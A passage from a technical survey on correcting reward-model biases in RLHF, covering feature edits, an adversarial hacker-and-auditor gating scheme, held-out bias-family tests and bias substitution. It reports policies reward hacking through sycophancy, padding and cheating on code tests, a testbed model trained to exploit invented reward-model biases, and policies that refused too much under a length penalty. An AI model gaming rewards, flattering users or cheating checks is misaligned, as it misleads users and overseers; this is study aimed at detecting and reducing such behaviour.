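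For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one, ranks them again by how far each correction would move the scores, and adds the two ranks. It applies the top correction alone or combines up to four. This step needs answers and scores but no preference labels. In tests on JudgeBiasBench, 100 pairs gave the same top attribute as the full dataset 89% of the time.

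With up to four corrections, average accuracy across five reward models rose on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | BiasReducer | Gain (points) | Gain from RRM-style fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench, style biases | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 | 4.6 |

These gains are large for a method that leaves most of the network unchanged. But all three benchmarks mostly put the suspect feature in the worse answer, so a reward model that penalized length and formatting would also do well. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

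Training policies gives better evidence that the edits do more than penalize style. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies against RM-Mistral-7B, with and without the edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate 100 answers from each. The edits lowered the share of needlessly long answers from 74% to 58% for one policy and from 70% to 55% for the other. Quality on a ten-point scale rose from 4.29 to 4.53 for the first policy and stayed at about 4.0 for the second.

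BiasReducer chooses only among seven named attributes. Its features match those attributes only approximately, with an average correlation of 0.55 between a feature and the measurement of its attribute. For one reward model, the sycophancy correction alone raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 4.4 points. That benchmark varies style rather than agreement with the user, so the correction probably removes more than sycophancy.

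A developer could add any bias a search finds to the list. To add triple spaces, for example, the developer would need a program that counts them and a set of answers with and without them. Nobody has tested extending the list this way, but it would take far fewer resources than retraining.

### Lowering the reward while the policy trains

Instead of changing the reward model, a developer can leave it alone and reduce the reward for answers that look like exploits. This is the approach of Adversarial Reward Auditing, by Beigi and colleagues. It first trains two networks against each other. The *hacker* is a policy that looks for high-scoring exploits, and the *auditor* is a small detector that reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The hacker earns

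$$R + 0.5 \log A$$

minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. It therefore does best with answers that score high and escape detection.

The auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are preferred answers from the original data that also pass a task-specific check. For exploits, it uses hacker answers with a high value of

$$S = (1 - C) \times G$$

Here $G$ measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. $C$ measures whether the hacker's answer earned its score in the usual way, by comparing two directions in the internal state, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the hacker's. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the hacker's 2.0. Then $G$ is 1. If the two directions nearly match and $C$ is 0.9,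 $S$ is only 0.1, and the answer is probably just very good. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 0.8, and the answer is a likely exploit. The auditor also keeps training on up to 1,000 older hacker answers that it had missed, so that it does not forget earlier tricks.

The researchers then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy with the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. An answer that scores 3 keeps 2.4 points if $A$ is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 2, but only 0.12 if $A$ is 0.2. Anyone implementing this needs to shift the scores so that they are positive. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary, and multiplying a score of −3 by a small number would raise the reward for a suspected exploit.

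To separate the value of the gate from the value of the hacker's exploits, Beigi and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model on those exploits and trained a policy against the result. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | No defence | Adv-RM | Retrained on the exploits | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
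| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the exploits accounts for 79% of the total fall in sycophancy and 64% of the fall in cheating. The gate adds a good deal more, especially for code, and it preserves helpfulness, which retraining reduced by almost nine points. The pattern was the same with two other language models. Beigi and colleagues say the gate helps because a policy can eventually find a way around a reward model that was repaired once, while the auditor checks every answer. However, they retrained only once, and more rounds of search and retraining might have narrowed the gap.

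The auditor's protection transfers between some tasks. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Transfer to and from code was much weaker. The sycophancy auditor reduced cheating on code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%. An ordinary drift penalty did about as well, reducing it to 47.9% for Llama-2-7B, whose other figures closely match those in the transfer test. Training one auditor on all three tasks worked nearly as well as training three separate ones.

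Exploits also transferred. When a model was trained only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. A developer who finds one serious exploit should therefore test for unrelated ones.

The method needs ground truth both to check genuine examples, which requires a test for each task, and to choose $\gamma$, which requires a measure of how often the policy cheats. Code and factual questions provide both, but open-ended advice usually provides neither. The auditor is also weak against biases that the annotators had. If they usually chose the confident answer, the direction from rejected to preferred answers includes confidence. An overconfident exploit then has a high $C$ and a low $S$, so it is unlikely to become a training example. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

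Gating leaves the reward model's faults in place, so anyone who uses the same reward model elsewhere also needs the auditor. Gating suits a developer who controls the whole training process and has checkable tasks. Retraining or editing is better for a reward model that other people will use.

### How much to correct

A correction that is too strong turns a bias into its opposite. In the two-number example, $\lambda = 2$ makes the short wrong answer beat the long correct one. BiasReducer can choose such a correction because it searches for the largest change within its accuracy limit. For one reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, it chose a length correction of 1.5, which by itself would reverse the original length effect and leave it half as strong.

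A single setting may also be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. The Allen Institute's reward model often scored short wrong answers above long correct ones in the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, but it favoured longer answers on JudgeBiasBench. There, pairing a longer wrong answer with a shorter right one overturned 38.2% of its correct verdicts. Reducing its reward for length on every prompt would help on JudgeBiasBench but worsen the errors on the mathematics test.

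A developer can detect overcorrection by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary pairs with its accuracy on biased pairs, in which the worse answer has the feature. An uncorrected model does worse on the biased pairs, and a neutral one should do about equally well on both. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B that scored 79.8% on ordinary pairs and 60.0% on biased ones. After they added bias-focused data, it scored 77.2% and 83.7%. The higher score on biased pairs suggests that the corrected model learned to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer. Gemini's filter may have made the biased pairs somewhat easier, so the 6.5-point gap could overstate the problem.

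Their experiments also show how ordinary accuracy falls as the dose increases. They trained a language model to act as a judge with different amounts of bias-focused data:

| Biased pairs per four ordinary pairs | Correct verdicts that turned wrong | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7% | 80.4% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 72.3% | 57.3% |
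| 4 | 11.9% | 75.2% | 53.2% |

One biased pair for every four ordinary ones gave the full benefit with little downside. Adding more biased pairs did not improve robustness further, and it lowered accuracy on two general benchmarks, RewardBench and RMB. Reward models were less affected by the extra pairs, but their accuracy on JudgeBench, another general benchmark, still fell from 62.3% to 57.1% at the highest ratio. A developer should therefore try several ratios and stop adding biased pairs when the bias measure levels off.

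But ordinary accuracy can also fall because a correction worked. In the earlier example, people chose the confident answer 85% of the time and the correct answer 75% of the time. A biased reward model that follows tone predicts 85% of those choices, while a perfectly corrected one that follows correctness predicts 75%, so the correction lowers accuracy by ten points. BiasReducer would have rejected it because its limit is two points. The relevant measure is accuracy on pairs that an independent judge has relabelled for quality.

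The same trade-off applies to the gate. On average, the auditor gave genuine answers a probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, answers with these probabilities keep 79% and 4% of their reward. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 cuts the exploit's share to almost nothing, but the genuine answer keeps only half. Nearly all of the extra penalty falls on genuine answers because exploits already keep so little at $\gamma = 2$.

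The right correction for length may depend on how long the answer already is. A fixed penalty per word can overcorrect long answers and undercorrect short ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and score instead of assuming that every extra word has the same effect.

Even a well-fitted correction can change a policy's behavior in unexpected ways. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of a length correction during policy training. Answers became 35% shorter without the correction and 34% longer with the full correction. The full correction also gave the highest accuracy through most of the run, so tuning the strength to keep length constant might have produced a less accurate policy.

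## Testing on families of bias kept out of training

A method meant to handle unnamed biases has to work on biases that its developers didn't use to build it. Nobody can test a reward model on a bias that is still unknown, but developers can leave a known kind of bias out when they build the correction, then test on it. Biases of one kind, such as padding or flattery, form a *bias family*, which stays in or out of training as a whole. The design comes from image recognition, where *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) proposed testing classifiers on kinds of attack left out of their training.

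### How to hold out a family

Developers should group biases into families by mechanism rather than by name. Jargon and prestigious wording belong in the same family because both make an answer look expert without improving it. If a developer trains a reward model against jargon and then tests it on prestigious wording, the result is weak evidence of how the model will handle unknown biases.

Families with different mechanisms can still overlap in the test pairs. Suppose padding is in training and flattery is held out, but the flattering answers are also longer. A model that has learned to penalize length will do well on the flattery pairs. A quick check is to run a few crude rules on the held-out pairs, such as "choose the shorter answer" or "choose the one with less formatting". If a rule does much better than chance, the developer should rebuild the pairs with that property matched.

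The rewriting model can also leak information from training to test. In many correction sets, a language model such as GPT-4o writes the bias into the rejected answer only, so a reward model could reduce its loss by penalizing traces of GPT-4o's editing. If GPT-4o also edited the test pairs, this would look like transfer to every family. Using a different rewriter for the test pairs helps. So does rewriting both answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

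The held-out family then has to stay out of three stages:

- *Search.* The developer discards any discovered bias that belongs to the family and removes examples of it from the prompts that ask a language model for candidates.
- *Training.* No correction pair should differ in the held-out feature. The original preference data can stay, because that is where the bias came from.
- *Tuning.* The developer chooses the strength of the correction, the mix of data and the stopping point using only the trained families and ordinary pairs.

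Tuning is the easiest stage to get wrong. A developer who uses the held-out result even once to choose between two settings has turned the test data into validation data.

The comparison also needs a control, a copy of the reward model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs. Extra data can help by itself, as it did for *RewardExplainer*, where the control accounted for more than half of one model's gain. The developer should report results for trained families, held-out families and ordinary accuracy separately, because a combined score can rise from gains on the trained families alone.

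### A worked example

Suppose a developer has four families of bias and 200 test pairs for each. In every pair, the worse answer has the biased feature. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. The developer trains one corrected model on all four families and four more models that each leave out a different family. The numbers below are invented.

| Test pairs | Control | Trained on all four families | Trained without this family | Held-out gain over control (points) |
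|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 65% | 84% | 74% | +9 |
| Flattery | 59% | 80% | 60% | +1 |
| Invented authority | 58% | 79% | 69% | +11 |
| Formatting | 66% | 86% | 72% | +6 |
| Ordinary pairs | 82% | 81% | 80–81% | |

The correction adds about 20 points over the control when a family of bias is included in training, and an average of 6.75 points when the family is held out. About a third of the benefit therefore carries over on average, though almost none does for flattery.

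With 200 pairs, these figures are rough. The standard error of a single accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 3.1 points for the 74% on padding. For a gain, the two models score the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If the corrected model alone is right on $b$ pairs and the control alone is right on $c$, the standard error of the gain is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

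A nine-point gain on padding means 18 more correct pairs, for example $b = 30$ and $c = 12$. The standard error is 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. For flattery, with $b = 20$ and $c = 18$, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 7 points. The developer can't tell whether the correction did nothing for flattery or helped as much as it did with formatting. Halving the standard error would take 800 pairs.

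A harder problem with the average is that it covers only four families, while a claim about unnamed biases has to hold for new ones. Treating the four gains as the sample gives a 95% interval from roughly zero to 14 points. More pairs per family would narrow the interval only partly, because the gain itself may differ between families. The interval also assumes that these four families resemble the ones nobody has thought of, which is doubtful because people had already identified these four.

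### What the available test sets contain

Most developers will use existing test sets, and five are relevant here.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers in which one contains a subtle error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. For each prompt, GPT-4o produced good and bad answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons. In the Easy split, the good answer has the richer style. In the Normal split, both answers have the same style, and in the Hard split, the bad answer has the richer style.

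In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways. Some edits add quotation marks or empty phrases, some imitate typing errors or faulty speech recognition, and some apply only to code, mathematics or safety. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always presents its result in one format and the wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats cut accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. But most of the edits change both answers, so they test whether a ranking is stable. A reward model strongly biased toward quotation marks could pass the quotation test, because both answers receive them.

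RewardBench 2 mainly tests general accuracy. Most of its questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score about 25%. It is useful for checking that a correction has not damaged the model, but its questions do not isolate individual biases.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench. Two attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one fault but keep its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The answers in these 784 pairs are closely matched in length (average ratio 1.01). The other 419 pairs come from an older collection, LLMBar. Removing caveats from a good answer was among the most effective ways to fool reward models. One model preferred the answer with its caveats intact only 21% of the time.

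The fifth set is JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues used to compare judges.

| Test set | Size | What varies | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine pairings each | Length and Markdown | 44% to 69% on the Hard split for eight reward models |
| reWordBench | 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench | Wording, noise, answer format, code comments, jailbreak text | 54% to 78% by subject for an ordinary reward model, down from 71% to 94% before the edits |
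| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | General quality, including facts, mathematics, instructions and safety | 72% to 79% for four reward models |
| RewardHackBench | 1,203 pairs in 13 types | Fake authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic content, polished style | 68% to 84% for eight reward models |
| JudgeBiasBench | 12 biases | Features such as length, formatting and needless detail | Two strong reward models lose 11% and 23% of their correct verdicts |

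The reWordBench figures date from 2025 and the others from 2026. Some evidence suggests that RM-Bench scores matter in practice. Accuracy on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of policies trained against the same reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. That result comes from only four reward models and narrowly misses statistical significance.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes another set, PreferenceHack, whose layout suits a held-out design. Each of its six splits has 80 training examples and 920 test examples. With 920 pairs, the standard error of the padding gain in the worked example would fall from 3.2 points to about 1.5.

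### Test sets that share families, and sometimes pairs

These test sets share some families of bias. RM-Bench varies style only in length and formatting, and JudgeBiasBench also includes both. A developer who trains on the biases in one and tests on the other uses new prompts without keeping those two families out of training. Fake authority in RewardHackBench also works the same way as the unsourced quotations found by the search for biases in words.

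Some test sets share pairs. All 419 LLMBar pairs in RewardHackBench came from RewardBench's Chat Hard section, and reWordBench consists of edited RewardBench pairs. Anyone who chose a version of a reward model by its RewardBench score, as was done for Adv-RM, has already tuned on the original pairs.

The base model's training data can also cover a family of bias that the developer meant to hold out. Many current reward models were trained on the Skywork preference collection, which includes OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias. A correction that adds no formatting pairs may therefore start from a model already trained on such pairs. Before calling a family held out, a developer should search the base model's training data for it.

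### When the benchmark steers the training

*Patterning in Practice* reports a large gain without a held-out test. The reweighting by Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2 over five training runs. How to interpret that gain depends on which losses were used to compute the weights.

The method uses estimates of how each training pair affects the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits to solve for pair weights that should move all three losses in a chosen direction. For the main result, that direction raised the loss on Easy, lowered it slightly on Normal and lowered it on Hard. The researchers swapped the labels of the roughly 5% of pairs that received negative weights, then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

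So Wang and colleagues used every comparison in the Hard split to steer the weights, and measured the gain on the same split. The 14.2-point gain shows that the method can move a chosen benchmark loss in the intended direction, but it isn't evidence about unnamed biases, or even about new prompts with the same biases. They acknowledge this. They used RewardBench 2 as an outside check, but because they also consulted it when choosing the direction and strength of the reweighting, they call it a validation benchmark. Accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points.

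The gain on Hard looks more like a trade-off than an overall improvement, because accuracy fell by 14.0 points on Easy and 1.5 on Normal, leaving overall accuracy 0.4 points lower. This is roughly the pattern expected if a reward model stops favouring long, formatted answers without getting better at spotting errors. The gain on Hard also varied by subject, from 36.0 points for chat to 0.3 for code, even though the code losses had helped to steer the weights.

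A second version used 15 losses, one for each combination of five subjects and three splits. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3. Steering more finely towards RM-Bench improved accuracy there and did more damage on RewardBench 2, as one would expect if the weights were partly fitting RM-Bench itself.

Results from a rival method give a rough idea of how much such access helps. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses internal features of a reward model that respond to Markdown. It found those features using 500 pairs written separately from RM-Bench, and improved results on the Hard split by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. For one of the six, Wang and colleagues quote a gain of 9.2 points with the separate pairs and 13.2 when the features came from RM-Bench's own examples. The lower figure is a fairer test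 of new prompts because it uses the separate pairs. But the method targets formatting, so neither figure shows how well it works on a family left out.

A developer could turn *Patterning in Practice* into a held-out test by using only RM-Bench to compute the weights and choose the settings, then measuring sycophancy and fake authority once on length-matched pairs.

### Does a correction carry over to other families?

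Wu and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained a reward model on paraphrases alone, adding a penalty whenever an answer and its paraphrase received different scores:

$$L = (r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ is 10. Their control used the same paraphrases as extra rated answers, without the penalty. They then tested all the models on paraphrases and on the other reWordBench edits.

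| Part of RewardBench | Model | Original pairs | After the edits | Fall on edits other than paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.9 |
| | Control | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.7 |
| | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 17.1 |
| | Control | 67.5% | 54.6% | 13.3 |
| | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.9 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.1 |
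| | Control | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.4 |
| | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 86.6% | 65.9% | 21.9 |
| | Control | 85.2% | 67.0% | 19.3 |
| | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 16.6 |

On the chat pairs, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy on untrained edits by almost half. Part of that improvement comes from a lower starting point, because a model that gets fewer original pairs right has less accuracy to lose. Accuracy after the edits is a better measure of transfer, and on that measure the penalized model beats the control by 0.5 to 3.1 points. On safety, both the control and the penalized model did worse than the ordinary model.

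The gain is real but modest, and it may not come from learning to handle paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop caused by paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. The penalty may just have made the scores steadier. Some of the "other" edits are also paraphrases in effect, such as translating an answer into Spanish and back.

*HARVE* separates the corrected faults from the uncorrected ones more cleanly. It finds the directions in a reward model's internal state that are associated with particular faults and subtracts them from the last layer, much as BiasReducer does. For each of eight reward models, Liu and colleagues corrected the three or four professional fault types on which the model did worst. Accuracy rose by 15 to 36 points on those types and changed by −1.9 to +4.4 points on the remaining types.

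The training pairs included none from two categories, off-topic answers and polished style. Accuracy on off-topic answers rose by 5.7 points on average, but most of the gain came from three models, and two others got worse. Accuracy on polished style fell by about one point on average, so correcting fake authority, broken reasoning and sycophancy in legal answers evidently did little to improve it. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training pairs didn't help much either. Average style accuracy rose by about 1.2 points with five ordinary pairs for every benchmark pair and fell by about 0.7 points with three ordinary pairs, so the failure to transfer was not unique to editing.

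Beigi and colleagues also found transfer between families in their gated-reward experiments, strong between sycophancy and length but weak for code. Together, these results suggest that a correction for one family carries over to some neighbouring families but not others, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

### Evidence from language models

Two studies held out families of bias more deliberately, but they tested language models rather than reward models. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of one social bias, such as gender stereotypes, and tested them on nine types, including age, disability and nationality. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers, generalized better to other types than training on good answers alone. Training on gender bias alone worked about as well as training on every type.

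That is encouraging, but the training sets were unequal, with 993 examples for gender, 3,923 for race and 319 for religion. The transfer may also come from models learning to answer "cannot tell", which counts as bias-free because the test questions give too little information to choose between two people. After DPO training on all the bias types, Llama-3.1-8B's bias-free score rose from 52.4% to 58.6%. Its "cannot tell" answers rose from 24.6% to 37.3%, while it gave fewer answers that went against the stereotype. A model that learns to decline ambiguous questions improves on all nine families at once. A reward model could similarly learn a general preference for short, plain answers, which would improve scores on many bias tests but hurt users who need detail.

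An auditing testbed from Anthropic is instead meant to make a model exploit biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented reward-model biases, such as rewarding chocolate in every recipe. They then used DPO to train the model to exploit 46 of them and held out five. One classifier checked whether a bias could have applied to an answer and another whether it did, and the researchers removed training examples that failed either check for a held-out bias. To measure the result, they wrote 100 prompts per bias on which exploiting it would be plainly inappropriate.

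DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Imitating high-reward answers increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced it for the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter caused this reduction. It may have missed examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, and imitating even a few of these could have taught the model not to exploit that bias, turning an increase into a decrease.

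The five biases were also new only to the last stage of training, because the earlier documents had described them. The researchers also tested biases that appeared in none of the documents, introducing them through a news article in the prompt. The Llama model showed only a small increase in exploitation, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

This experiment tests a policy that exploits biases, not whether a repaired reward model stops rewarding them. Policies and reward models could generalize differently, but the same design would work well for reward models. A developer could plant 50 arbitrary biases in a reward model by adding small bonuses to the scores it learns from, correct it using 45 of them, and measure what remains of the other five. The developer would know the true size of every bias and could rotate the held-out five until each bias had been held out. Fifty planted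 biases would also give a much better estimate of transfer than four familiar families, provided they differed in mechanism and not just in wording.

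## Checking whether a correction removed a bias or moved it

A corrected reward model can pass every held-out test and still train a worse policy, because those tests use answers collected in advance. A policy in training writes new answers and shifts them towards whatever the corrected reward favours. If developers stop rewarding length, for example, the policy may start to sound more confident instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out this outcome.

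### What a correction changes

The *audit distribution* is the fixed set of answers a developer uses to evaluate a reward model, such as the pairs in RewardBench. The *policy-induced distribution* is the set of answers a policy writes after being optimized against the reward model. Correcting the reward model changes the answers the policy learns to write, but not the audit answers.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a correction by what it does on the audit answers. They approximate the reward model's scores by a weighted sum of measured features, choosing the weights that give the smallest squared error. The weight on a feature, $g$, is the reward model's *linear reliance* on it. A single-feature correction makes one of these weights smaller, and the standard version subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

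$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_{\text{length}} \times \text{length}(x,y)$$

Refitting the corrected scores on the same answers gives a weight of exactly zero on length and leaves every other weight unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so the check will always pass.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that length and confidence both follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. The reward is $a \times \text{length} + b \times \text{confidence}$. If the drift penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. The averages then move to

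$$\text{mean length} = \frac{a + \rho b}{\beta}, \qquad \text{mean confidence} = \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}$$

Let $a$, $b$ and $\beta$ all be 1. The correction removes length from the reward, which sets $a$ to 0.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Reward | Mean length | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Length + confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | Confidence only | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | Length + confidence | 1.5 | 1.5 |
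| +0.5 | Confidence only | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, long answers tend to hedge. The reward for length was therefore keeping confidence down, and removing it raises the policy's average confidence from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. When the correlation is +0.5, long answers tend to sound sure, and the same correction lowers average confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. In general, confidence changes by $-\rho a/\beta$, so the sign of the correlation determines whether the correction makes the second bias worse or better.

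The scale of the scores matters too. With a correlation of +0.5, the correction reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 1.73 to 1. Some training programs rescale rewards to a constant spread, which here would mean multiplying the corrected reward by 1.73. That would raise mean confidence to 1.73, above the original 1.5. This increase would not show up in ranking accuracy, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

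Developers also cannot assume they know whether two biases are positively or negatively correlated. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post, so a length penalty on those answers could encourage sycophancy. But Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy did more of both, which suggests a positive correlation.

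### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that favours triple spaces. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt, and subtracted a length penalty:

$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

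They trained policies with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and 600 steps for each policy. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also gave the probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
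|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At $\lambda = 8$, the policy was also more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and its stated confidence was less predictive of which answers were right. Neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

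The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that the bias moved to confidence. Stated confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from extra wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models favour confident answers, but they did not count refusals or test whether this reward model rewarded confidence more in the policy's own answers. The penalty may simply have been too strong. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

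Other length penalties have had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar penalty became over-cautious and refused too much. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* found milder effects in two small models trained on mathematics with a penalty on the length of their written reasoning. The models took some lazy shortcuts, but none that seemed very worrying, and their reasoning became more faithful on a test with planted hints. A policy probably gains less by sounding sure in mathematics because its answers can be checked.

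### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. They look at how true quality changed and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the corrected one moved.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
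| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

In a contaminated success, removing one bias improves quality more than the resulting shift in another feature harms it. Developers can easily mistake this for a plain success because quality did improve. Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer.

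These definitions count movement in either direction. In the two-feature example with a correlation of +0.5, confidence fell, but the classification would still count this as another feature moving. A developer should therefore report the direction along with the label, because a fall in an unwanted feature is usually an improvement.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. For the same reward model, a length correction estimated from people's choices may lead to a different outcome than one estimated from a language model's choices.

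### Why no score on the audit answers is enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical results on the audit answers. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and every other score that depends only on those answers. It holds even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer.

The proof keeps the audit answers, the reward model and the correction fixed, and changes only the starting policy. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and correctness, and only correctness makes an answer better. The three features are unrelated in the audit answers, and the correction removes length. In the four starting policies, however, length goes with the other two features to different degrees. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives:

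| Length–confidence correlation | Length–correctness correlation | Mean confidence, before and after | Mean correctness, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.25, 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5 instead of the −0.5 in this table. Confidence therefore falls in the proof rather than rising as it does here, but the argument works with either value.

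All four corrected policies end up with the same average confidence and correctness, so testing the corrected policy alone would not separate the four cases. The outcomes differ because the uncorrected policies differ, and the audit answers contain no information about those. A developer therefore has to optimize against both the corrected and the uncorrected reward.

The theorem assumes that the audit answers come from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. If they come from the starting policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate the effect of optimization by weighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy often produces answers that the starting policy almost never produces, and many exploits are such answers.

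Audit scores are still useful as rough predictors. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

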